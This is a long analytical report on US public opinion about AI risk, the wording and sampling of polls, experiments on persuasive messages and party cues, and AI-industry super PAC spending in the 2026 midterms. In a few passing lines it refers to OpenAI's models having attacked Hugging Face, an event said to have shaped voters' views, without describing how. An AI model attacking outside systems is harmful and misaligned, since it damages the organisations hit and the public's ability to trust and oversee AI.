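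Two weeks after Trump's "hoax" posts, 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast. Trump evidently had not persuaded most Republicans that AI development didn't need to slow down. The Republican share may have been higher before the posts, however, and the posts could have widened the gap between the parties by making fear of AI seem disloyal to Republicans.

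Young adults are especially negative about AI, although they are among the most familiar with it. Gallup found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Pew's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) connects their growing concern to jobs. Their worry is reasonable because they have more of their working lives ahead of them. They also vote less than older people, which reduces their influence on elections.

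Some of these differences are unreliable because the groups are small. The Annenberg center's second wave included 213 people under 30, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points for that group. The 17-point gap between young and old on AI's effect on the country is probably real, but the 4-point gap on regulation may not be. The center's figures for independents are even less reliable. Its press release said 72 percent of independents in the first wave wanted more regulation, but its later report gives 61 percent for the same wave, apparently because the report groups independents with people who did not state a party.

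### Fear of extinction and voters' priorities

Voters' beliefs about AI may matter little at election time. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, only about 2 percent both thought extinction likely and named AI.

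Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district that resembles the country. About 81,000 of them think AI will probably end humanity, but about 75,000 of those consider at least two other issues more important. A candidate who doesn't mention extinction could lose at most the remaining 6,000 votes, and some of those people would vote for that candidate anyway.

Another 12,000 voters in the district would rank AI highly without expecting extinction. Some are presumably worried about their jobs, and a few may want AI to develop faster. People who expect AI to kill everyone seem barely more likely than others to treat it as a major political issue. About 7 percent of them ranked AI among their top two issues (2/27), compared with between 5 and 6 percent of everyone else (4/73), and rounding could account for that difference.

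That is surprising if respondents mean what they say. Some may think extinction is centuries away, or that no politician can prevent it. Others may have agreed with an alarming idea they had not thought about before, then soon forgotten it. The "top two" question also leaves out an issue that someone ranks third, even if it would decide their vote between two similar candidates.

The think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) found a similar lack of urgency in an April 2023 poll of 2,444 adults. It estimated that 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. When it asked which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war.

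Because AI is a low priority for most voters, a politician can usually vote against a popular AI bill without much political risk. Companies that oppose the bill will remember the vote, while most voters who disagree with it will be focused on other issues. A politician who wants to campaign on AI would probably do better to talk about jobs or electricity bills than about extinction, since most people who rank AI highly as an issue do not expect it to cause extinction.

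But salience can change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, compares AI to abortion. Polls had found that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. The political scientist V. O. Key argued that politicians pay attention to this kind of latent opinion because they have to guess what voters will be angry about by the next election. A legislator who expects an AI disaster might support a safety law now to avoid blame later.

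The Argument polled voters between May 29 and June 3, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned. The share of voters who put AI in their top two may well have grown since.

### Support for delaying or banning superintelligence

People who want more regulation of AI don't necessarily want to stop the development of superintelligence. The best-known poll on stopping it is from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025, and released the results in October with its *Statement on Superintelligence*.

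In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 percent of respondents said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The same share wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. For "expert-level" AI, which would be less capable, 40 percent wanted to wait for proof of safety and another 17 percent wanted it never to exist. Half expected superhuman AI within five years.

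The 64 percent includes both people who want superintelligence as soon as engineers can control it and people who would forbid it forever. The figure is good evidence that people want proof of safety first, but weak evidence of how many want a permanent ban.

Only 5 percent of respondents wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the statement, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence," a figure he gets by subtracting 5 from 100. But only 64 percent chose to wait for proof or never build it. The other 31 percent had some intermediate view or none, so counting all of them as opponents of a race is misleading.

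The press release, which the institute's website now dates March 2026, lists prominent signers of the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Another signer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

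The list of signers is evidence that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else. It doesn't measure how common support for the idea is, because the signers selected themselves. Even if all of the statement's roughly 71,000 signers were American adults, they would make up about 1 in 3,700 of the country's adults.

Under the statement, the ban would stay in place until there is "strong public buy-in", which would give polls an unusual role in deciding when to lift it. If a government adopted the statement as law, officials would have to decide how much support is "strong" and who writes the poll question. AI companies would also have a reason to spend heavily on persuading the public that superintelligence is safe.

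### How wording and samples change the results

The Future of Life Institute gave respondents short descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI and asked about benefits as well as risks. Some explanation was necessary, since few people have a settled opinion about superintelligence. But people who have just learned a term from a survey can easily take their opinion from the survey too, and Rethink Priorities calls such answers "pseudo-opinions."

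Shortly after thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research, the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether they supported a pause. In one version of the question, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities repeated the question in 2023 to test the effect of wording, but wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed and added that others disagreed.

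| | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, three versions | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, more balanced wording | 51% | 25% |

Support for a pause was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with the more balanced question. Wording may not fully explain the difference, because 60 percent still supported a pause when one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition. The two organizations also used different samples. Either way, about twice as many people supported a pause as opposed it.

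The description of AI may have reversed survey results on the broader question of whether it will do more good or harm. In early 2023, Monmouth University told people that AI meant "computers that can think for themselves," and 9 percent expected more good than harm, while 41 percent expected more harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities did not use that description and offered more answers to choose from. It found that 48 percent expected more good and 31 percent more harm.

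The share of Americans who expect AI to cause human extinction also depends on the time frame in the question. In the same Rethink Priorities poll, 9 percent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50. When YouGov asked without a time limit, 44 percent called it at least somewhat likely.

Agreement bias is people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. Researchers can estimate it from the Wisconsin survey because Eom and colleagues asked people whether AI in science and technology would "make life better for the average person" and also whether it would "make life worse."

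| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make life better | 45.4% | 28.7% | 25.9% |
| AI will make life worse | 34.9% | 30.4% | 34.6% |

If everyone answered consistently, the same people would agree that AI will make life better and disagree that it will make life worse. But 45.4 percent agreed with the first statement and only 34.6 percent disagreed with the second, a difference of about 11 points. Similarly, the share who agreed with the second statement was 9 points higher than the share who disagreed with the first. Some people may sincerely think AI will make life better in some ways and worse in others, so about 10 points is closer to an upper limit on the bias than a measurement of it. Still, asking only one of these questions could have made the public look noticeably more hopeful or more fearful than it is.

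Ambiguous questions cause other errors. In the Annenberg center's first wave, 5 percent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China," and 43 percent expected a negative one. Respondents may have thought that competition itself would get worse, and the center's own press release describes the subject as "U.S.-China relations." The result therefore does not necessarily show that Americans reject the argument that AI will help their country compete.

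Samples can also exaggerate support. Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take surveys for money. Such opt-in samples are cheap, and pollsters can weight them to match the population by age, sex and education. But people who sign up may differ from the population in ways that weighting doesn't correct, and some click through the questions without reading them. In Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), 12 percent of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Careless answers inflate the apparent share of people who hold any unusual view, including the view that AI will cause extinction.

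Pew recruits people for its own panel by mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses, so nobody can volunteer. *Methodology* (Park 2026) reports that 88 percent of the panelists Pew contacted in October answered, but the response rate was 3 percent when counting everyone who ignored the original invitation or later dropped out. The margin of error of 1.5 points covers only chance, so it would not include the bias that would result if people who distrust technology were less willing to join a panel that mostly answers online. Random samples are still much more reliable than opt-in ones, partly because people with strong views or false identities have fewer ways to get in.

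Subtracting 10 points for these errors would reduce the Future of Life Institute's 64 percent to roughly 54 percent, though the errors may overlap or offset each other. A majority that small could disappear if voters heard that a delay would cost money or let China get ahead. Randomized message tests are a better way to measure how such arguments affect support.

Support for more regulation is more consistent across surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center and Quinnipiac both used random samples, worded their questions differently, and found that about 70 percent of people wanted more. Even among those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 percent told Annenberg that the government had done too little. But the answers don't show which rules people want. In the same survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states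 to, and the rest were unsure. People can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to block state laws, though supporters of preemption might cite this result.

### What AI researchers think

In the 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers that Alexander cites, 72 percent said society should give AI safety research a higher priority. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." A researcher could give that answer while expecting people to lose control of their future but not to die.

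This survey and The Argument's poll measure different things, so comparing them can't show that experts are twice as worried as voters. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance thinks it is unlikely, and in the poll would have been among the 73 percent who did not call it likely. Many experts take the danger seriously, according to the survey, but that doesn't mean most of them expect it. Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher now. AI has advanced quickly since 2024, so he may be right, but only a new survey could confirm it.

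## Experiments on what changes people's views

Survey experiments can test whether a message changes people's views, at least if the message is short enough to fit in a survey. Polls can show that Republicans worry less about AI than Democrats do, but not whether anything Trump said made them worry less. Researchers have used survey experiments to test headlines about extinction and political advertisements about AI. Much less experimental evidence exists on the effects of party leaders, competition with China or expert consensus, so some of the best evidence on those comes from research on other topics.

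### How a survey experiment works

A survey experiment randomly selects which poll respondents see a particular message or wording, so a clear difference between the groups' answers is almost certainly due to that message or wording. One early experiment, in GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, varied whether people were asked if "AI," "robots" or both should be carefully managed. The choice of term did not change their answers.

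Surveying the same people before and after a message is less reliable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk at Harvard, 60 percent of the people who had known little about the subject rated the risk higher, and none rated it lower. The talk probably changed some minds, but a few people may have given the answer they thought the organizers wanted. The group also seems to have been tiny, because the paper gives odds of 512 to 1 against chance, which nine people all moving in the same direction would produce (2⁹ = 512). The audience had also chosen to attend, and 96 percent of those who answered both surveys agreed afterwards that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent in a national poll.

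### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics such as Kayser-Bril fear that talk of extinction makes people neglect the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

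One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read five about AI's immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT rewrote in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Respondents then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

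| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
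| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without the adjustment, about three or four would pass the test by chance even if all 69 were false (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

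The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of existential harm, but only by about 6 or 7 percent of the length of the five-point scale. Nearly all the ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, though mostly by no more than chance could explain. They should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm. The one drop, of 0.42 in the second experiment, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The third result has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so it is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 on a ten-point scale.

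Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right for individual readers, but Kayser-Bril's complaint was about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

### Messages that campaigners have tested

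Message tests, like the polls, suggest that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and underestimate how fast exponential processes grow. The researchers work for groups that want the public to push for AI governance, so they had good reason to find out which messages work and no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to do badly.

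The research company Engagious reached a compatible conclusion using focus groups, whose members turn a dial to show how they feel as they listen. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the most compelling case for safety rules began with present problems such as jobs and data centers, then moved to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophe. It worked with both conservatives and liberals. However, focus groups are small and have no control group, so they are better for choosing what to test than for measuring an effect.

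The largest set of experiments comes from Blue Rose Research, a company that studies what helps Democrats. Its report *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines tests of more than 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos with a populist message about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In the report's example, a speaker warns that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years and accuses corporations of wanting to keep all the profits.

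ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a technology think tank, objects that the 75 percent figure has no credible basis. That is a good reason not to run the advertisement, but it does not undermine the measurement, because a false claim can still persuade. A bigger problem for anyone interested in AI is that the script also promises a guaranteed job, free health care and protection from losing one's home. Random assignment can show that a video worked but not which part of it did, so viewers may have liked those promises and cared little about AI.

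The same difficulty affects comparisons between speakers. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. Researchers would have to attribute the same words to different people to separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the statement.

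### Competition with China

Pollsters often ask about the argument that regulation would let China win, but they seldom run experiments to test whether it changes people's views. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) asked voters to choose between stricter rules and leading China, and most chose the rules. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, says that the threat of China "can soften support for restrictions." Both could be right, because the argument could shrink a majority without eliminating it. An experiment could measure its effect by asking everyone the same question about rules but mentioning China to only a random half.

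The closest randomized evidence comes from a conjoint experiment in seven countries, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Respondents chose between packages of AI rules whose features varied at random. They tended to prefer packages that put safety before innovation and relied on public rather than private oversight. This is evidence about people's priorities, but it does not show what happens when a politician tells them that their country will lose.

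### Party cues

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leader stands on an issue. AI policy started without strong party cues. *How new issues become polarized* combines a survey of legislators with case studies and finds broad support from both parties in the early years, even for fairly controversial regulation. Some partisan differences have since appeared. The gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of OpenAI's reputation grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Cues from politicians could explain the wider gap, but so could the company's conduct or its closeness to the new administration.

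Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, told Democrats in a survey that Trump was a main sponsor of a bill to block state AI laws, and 71 percent wanted their leaders to oppose the bill. The group could have measured how much this cue mattered by leaving out Trump's name for a random half of them.

Published experiments on how party cues affect views of AI are hard to find, and the results on other subjects conflict. Ma and Miles (2025) told people which parties supported an imaginary trade agreement. People were significantly less likely to support the deal if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. A POLITICO experiment found that the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill Trump endorsed, according to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*. By some measures, his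 endorsement had more than twice the effect of one from other Republican lawmakers.

Yet a 2025 study by Rasmus Skytte found that most people barely changed their policy views when party cues came in real news stories, according to PoliSciData's summary, *Real News, Weak Party Cues*. Such stories usually contain more information about the policy than an invented one-line cue does, so readers have more than the cue to judge the policy by. If the same is true of AI, an experiment that showed people only a dismissive post by Trump would exaggerate the post's effect outside the experiment. His supporters were also hearing other Republicans contradict him. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

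### How to measure the effect of a dismissal

No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of Trump's "hoax" posts of September 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment, overlapped with them, running from August 21 to November 1, but its participants were asked to reflect on their own identities and were not shown anything Trump wrote.

A good test would need at least four groups. The first would read a neutral description of AI risk. The second would read the same description followed by a statement from an unnamed person calling the danger a hoax, and the third would read the same text with the statement attributed to Trump. The fourth would read the third group's text plus a reply from a Republican who disagrees, such as Ted Cruz. The difference between the second and third groups' views would measure Trump's influence separately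 from the appeal of the claim itself. Researchers could question the same people again some weeks later to see whether the effect lasts, as *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a survey experiment* did with cues on other issues.

The experiment would have to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point change in an evenly split opinion, each group needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people. Testing whether Trump moves Republicans would therefore take nearly 6,300 Republicans. Many academic studies are much smaller. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered Cornell experiment, has a planned sample of 250 people in each main group. With two groups of that size, a change in answers to a yes-or-no question would have to be at least about 12 or 13 points to be detected reliably.

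It is also too late for a clean test, because most people who follow politics have probably heard Trump's view by now. An experiment would therefore measure the effect of a reminder. If his supporters had already changed their minds in September, the reminder might do nothing, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the original posts had no effect.

Polls can't show whether Trump's statements changed people's views. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, cites the 47 percent of Republicans who opposed data centers that week as evidence against Trump's claim that the backlash was a Democratic hoax. The figure is fair evidence that the backlash was not confined to Democrats, but opposition might have been 55 percent without his posts, or 40 percent. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, has the same limitation. It found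 that 73 percent of Republicans put safety before innovation just after the president had mocked the danger, but they may have ignored him or not yet heard what he said.

### Correcting false claims about superintelligence

*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018), the companion to Baum's paper on politicized skepticism, reviews how to correct dismissals of AI risk if they persuade people. His clearest example of misinformation is Steven Pinker's statement that, as far as he knew, no projects were trying to build artificial general intelligence. Baum had counted 45 at the time. A fact-checker could rate that statement as true or false, but not a forecast that AI will never escape human control.

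Baum thought that preventing misinformation would usually be better than correcting it, because false beliefs persist. In one kind of experiment, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire and later learned that there had been no chemicals. They accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they explained the fire. In a later meta-analysis of 32 studies, published in 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky also found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation but do not entirely remove it.

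One of Baum's prevention strategies was to damage the reputations of people who spread falsehoods. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had sent randomly chosen state legislators letters warning that a bad fact-check could harm them, and those legislators then made fewer false statements. The study is unusually strong evidence because it measured what politicians did. Baum also warned that criticism can make people who build AI less willing to listen, and that professional contrarians may enjoy being criticized.

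Later research has not supported Baum's advice on the "backfire effect". He warned that telling people "X is false" could strengthen their belief in X, especially if they were paying little attention. But Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. Several psychologists Baum had relied on co-wrote *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, which advises against withholding corrections for fear of backfire.

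Baum also recommended "inoculation," or warning people about a false claim before they hear it, but the evidence for this is more disputed. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalyzed studies of games designed to teach people to spot fake news and found that players mainly became more suspicious of all news, including true stories. But a 2025 meta-analysis led by Almog Simchon concluded that inoculation helps people tell reliable news from unreliable news.

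He was more hopeful about appeals to expert consensus. Climate studies had found that telling people how many scientists agree increased both belief in global warming and support for policies against it. In 2024 Bojana Večkalov and colleagues tested such messages on more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. The messages made people's estimates of scientific agreement much more accurate, but only slightly raised their belief in climate change and their worry about it. They did not directly increase support for public action.

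Published tests of consensus statements about AI are hard to find, perhaps because there is little consensus among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out where they agree and why they differ, which is the sort of work Baum wanted done first. Researchers could already test a narrower statement, such as the finding that most surveyed AI researchers want safety research prioritized more. If people react as they did to the climate messages, they will learn what researchers think, but their own policy views won't change much.

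### Limits of the experiments

Most of these experiments show people a message once and question them immediately. In real life, people might hear that AI is a hoax every week for a year, which could have a much larger effect, or none if they stop listening. Survey respondents also read things they would otherwise scroll past, so a single message probably has a smaller effect outside the survey.

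Changes in the views people report can fade quickly. In *How Quickly We Forget* (2013), Seth Hill and colleagues found that most of the effect of American campaign advertisements was gone within days. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings cannot show whether the extinction headlines still had an effect a week later.

Most of the experiments also measured stated opinions rather than behavior. Even the Blue Rose tests recorded what people said about Democrats, not how they voted. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023), however, measured behavior by emailing more than 7,000 state legislators different messages about AI and recording which legislators clicked the links. Stories engaged the legislators about as well as expert information did.

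Finally, most respondents hear only one side, while voters also hear from opponents. The questionnaire for a University of Maryland survey (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) addressed this by including arguments for and against each proposal. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (University of Maryland, 2025) reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favored all five domestic proposals. Because everyone saw both sides, the survey can't show how much either argument changed people's views, but it suggests that people can still support regulation after hearing a fair case against it.

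## Campaign money and election results

It is hard to tell from an election which issue moved voters, because the candidates differ on many issues at once. The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which people who build AI or invest in it spent heavily. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That is about 2 percent of the $3.69 billion in outside spending on congressional races that Semblen counted in *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*.

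### The two networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a summary of election filings, lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The network copied the structure of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's group of super PACs. One arm, Think Big, works in Democratic races, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

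Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Brad Carson, the former congressman who fought the Great American AI Act, heads its parent nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition may matter little, because a restricted gift can free other donations for campaigning. Citation Needed's *Public First* also lists about $3.2 million from Anthropic employees to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from Dario Amodei and $400,000 from Jan Leike.

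| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on state AI laws | A national framework should override them | Keep them unless Congress passes a comprehensive law |
| Spending for or against federal candidates | $37.6 million in 50 races | At least $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Both networks have announced much larger sums than their super PACs' filings show. By April 2026, Leading the Future had said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but the filings show $80.8 million. Public First Action announced $80 million by the end of June, but its super PACs' filings show $12.9 million, less than they spent. Pledges and gifts to nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors, could explain much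 of the difference. The watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) has also accused Think Big and American Mission of illegally hiding whom they paid.

The two networks disagree less about policy than their rivalry suggests. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), both support some safeguards, and Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could replace state laws. Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act after Governor Hochul weakened it.

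Curi (2026) found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the television and digital ads of both networks largely avoided AI. Most of this advertising therefore does not fit the tobacco strategy of promoting doubt, because an ad that never mentions AI can't make voters doubt that it is dangerous. The ads could still weaken regulation by electing sympathetic legislators or frightening the others. When Leading the Future started, though, Fortune (2025) reported that it would help counter the case for regulation made by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which does sound like a plan to promote doubt.

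### New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan in 2026. The district is so heavily Democratic that the real contest was the primary. Think Big had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores by February 19, when Public First's Democratic arm entered the race with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Both sides spent far more after that.

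Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman, who won 39 percent of the vote. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, quotes Lasher telling "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

Bores, a leading supporter of AI regulation, lost after an industry group attacked him. His loss is weak evidence that voters rejected AI safety or that supporting it is politically dangerous, because the winner, Lasher, supported it too. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and after winning he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. A voter who cared only about AI regulation would have had little reason to prefer either candidate.

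Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He was the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Bores had polled in single digits before the attacks but finished second. The attacks may have helped him by making him better known, although his supporters' ads could also explain his rise.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. If so, Leading the Future may have gained something even though the seat went to another supporter of regulation. A legislator who saw that the group accepted the weakened RAISE Act but spent $8 million against Bores, who had pushed for a stronger version, might decide to compromise early. But that legislator might also see that Bores's allies spent more than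 twice as much to defend him.

Published totals for the race differ mainly because reporters counted different groups.

| Source | Total | Money counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $21.3 million | The two networks only |
| Stan | About $23 million | The two networks, with a higher figure for Public First |
| Rogelberg | $27 million | Leading the Future and all groups that supported Bores on AI safety |

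The lowest total, from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), closely matches the filings, which show $8.2 million against Bores and $13.2 million from Public First for him. Rogelberg's total includes $19 million for Bores, so other groups must have supplied nearly $6 million of it. One was You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen but focused mainly on AI regulation. Stan's figure of about $15 million from Public First is higher than the one in the filings. It may include money for other Democrats, since the filings show that the network spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats in all races. None of the totals includes Bloomberg's $10 million.

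### Keeping AI and cryptocurrency money apart

Many reports on the elections combine AI money with cryptocurrency money, which was more than twice as large. The writer Molly White, who runs the tracker behind Citation Needed's figures, counted $250 million from the two industries, including $170.5 million from cryptocurrency groups (White 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*).

The combined figures for AI and cryptocurrency groups make the AI groups look less successful in some races than they were. After the Illinois primaries in March, Fortune (2026) reported that the two industries had "spent big and lost often." The biggest loss was the $10.3 million that cryptocurrency groups spent against Senate candidate Juliana Stratton. Leading the Future lost one race there, backing Jesse Jackson Jr. for the House. But CNBC reported that by early July, 25 of its 28 candidates had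 won their primaries, two were still waiting for theirs, and only Jackson had lost. Every candidate that Public First had supported except Bores had also won.

The same problem affects a widely available figure for November. The morning after the election, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side the two industries supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. The industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races, including more than $64 million of cryptocurrency money to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate.

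### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, than on any other candidate in the general election. She was serving out the term of her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, who died in July. American Mission had supported him in the spring and then supported her. Reports of the network's spending on her range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, probably because some came out before the last filings.

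Her opponent, the pediatrician Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won about 51 percent to 47 percent with most of the vote counted, according to Raw Story's *Stunning upset in deep red South Carolina* (2026). No Democrat had won a Senate race in South Carolina since 1998, and Trump had carried the state by nearly 18 points in 2024.

*Annie Andrews pulls off stunning Senate upset in South Carolina* (Hunter, 2026) gives several reasons for the result besides the nickname. Andrews campaigned on health care and against Republican cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Graham had come through a bitter primary runoff that left Republicans divided, and critics questioned her experience and grasp of national security. A swing of more than 20 points almost certainly had several causes. The result shows that about $5 million from the AI industry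 was not enough for a weak candidate to win in a bad year.

### Safe seats and success rates

Except in South Carolina, the largest AI groups mostly stayed out of close races in the autumn. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, which one party is nearly certain to win.

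Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how much the public disliked AI. That is plausible, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the groups could also have ordinary reasons to spend this way. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, so donors have to spend in the spring to influence the choice. In the autumn, a small donation to a candidate who is sure to win can still earn goodwill from someone who will vote on AI bills for years.

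Supporting candidates who are almost sure to win also makes a group look more powerful than it is. Fairshake, for instance, told an industry newsletter that it had supported the winner in about 92 percent of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates those races by how close they were. Fairshake's preferred candidate won all 74 races in which that candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. That is 84 of 92 races overall, or 91 percent, but only 56 percent of the competitive ones.

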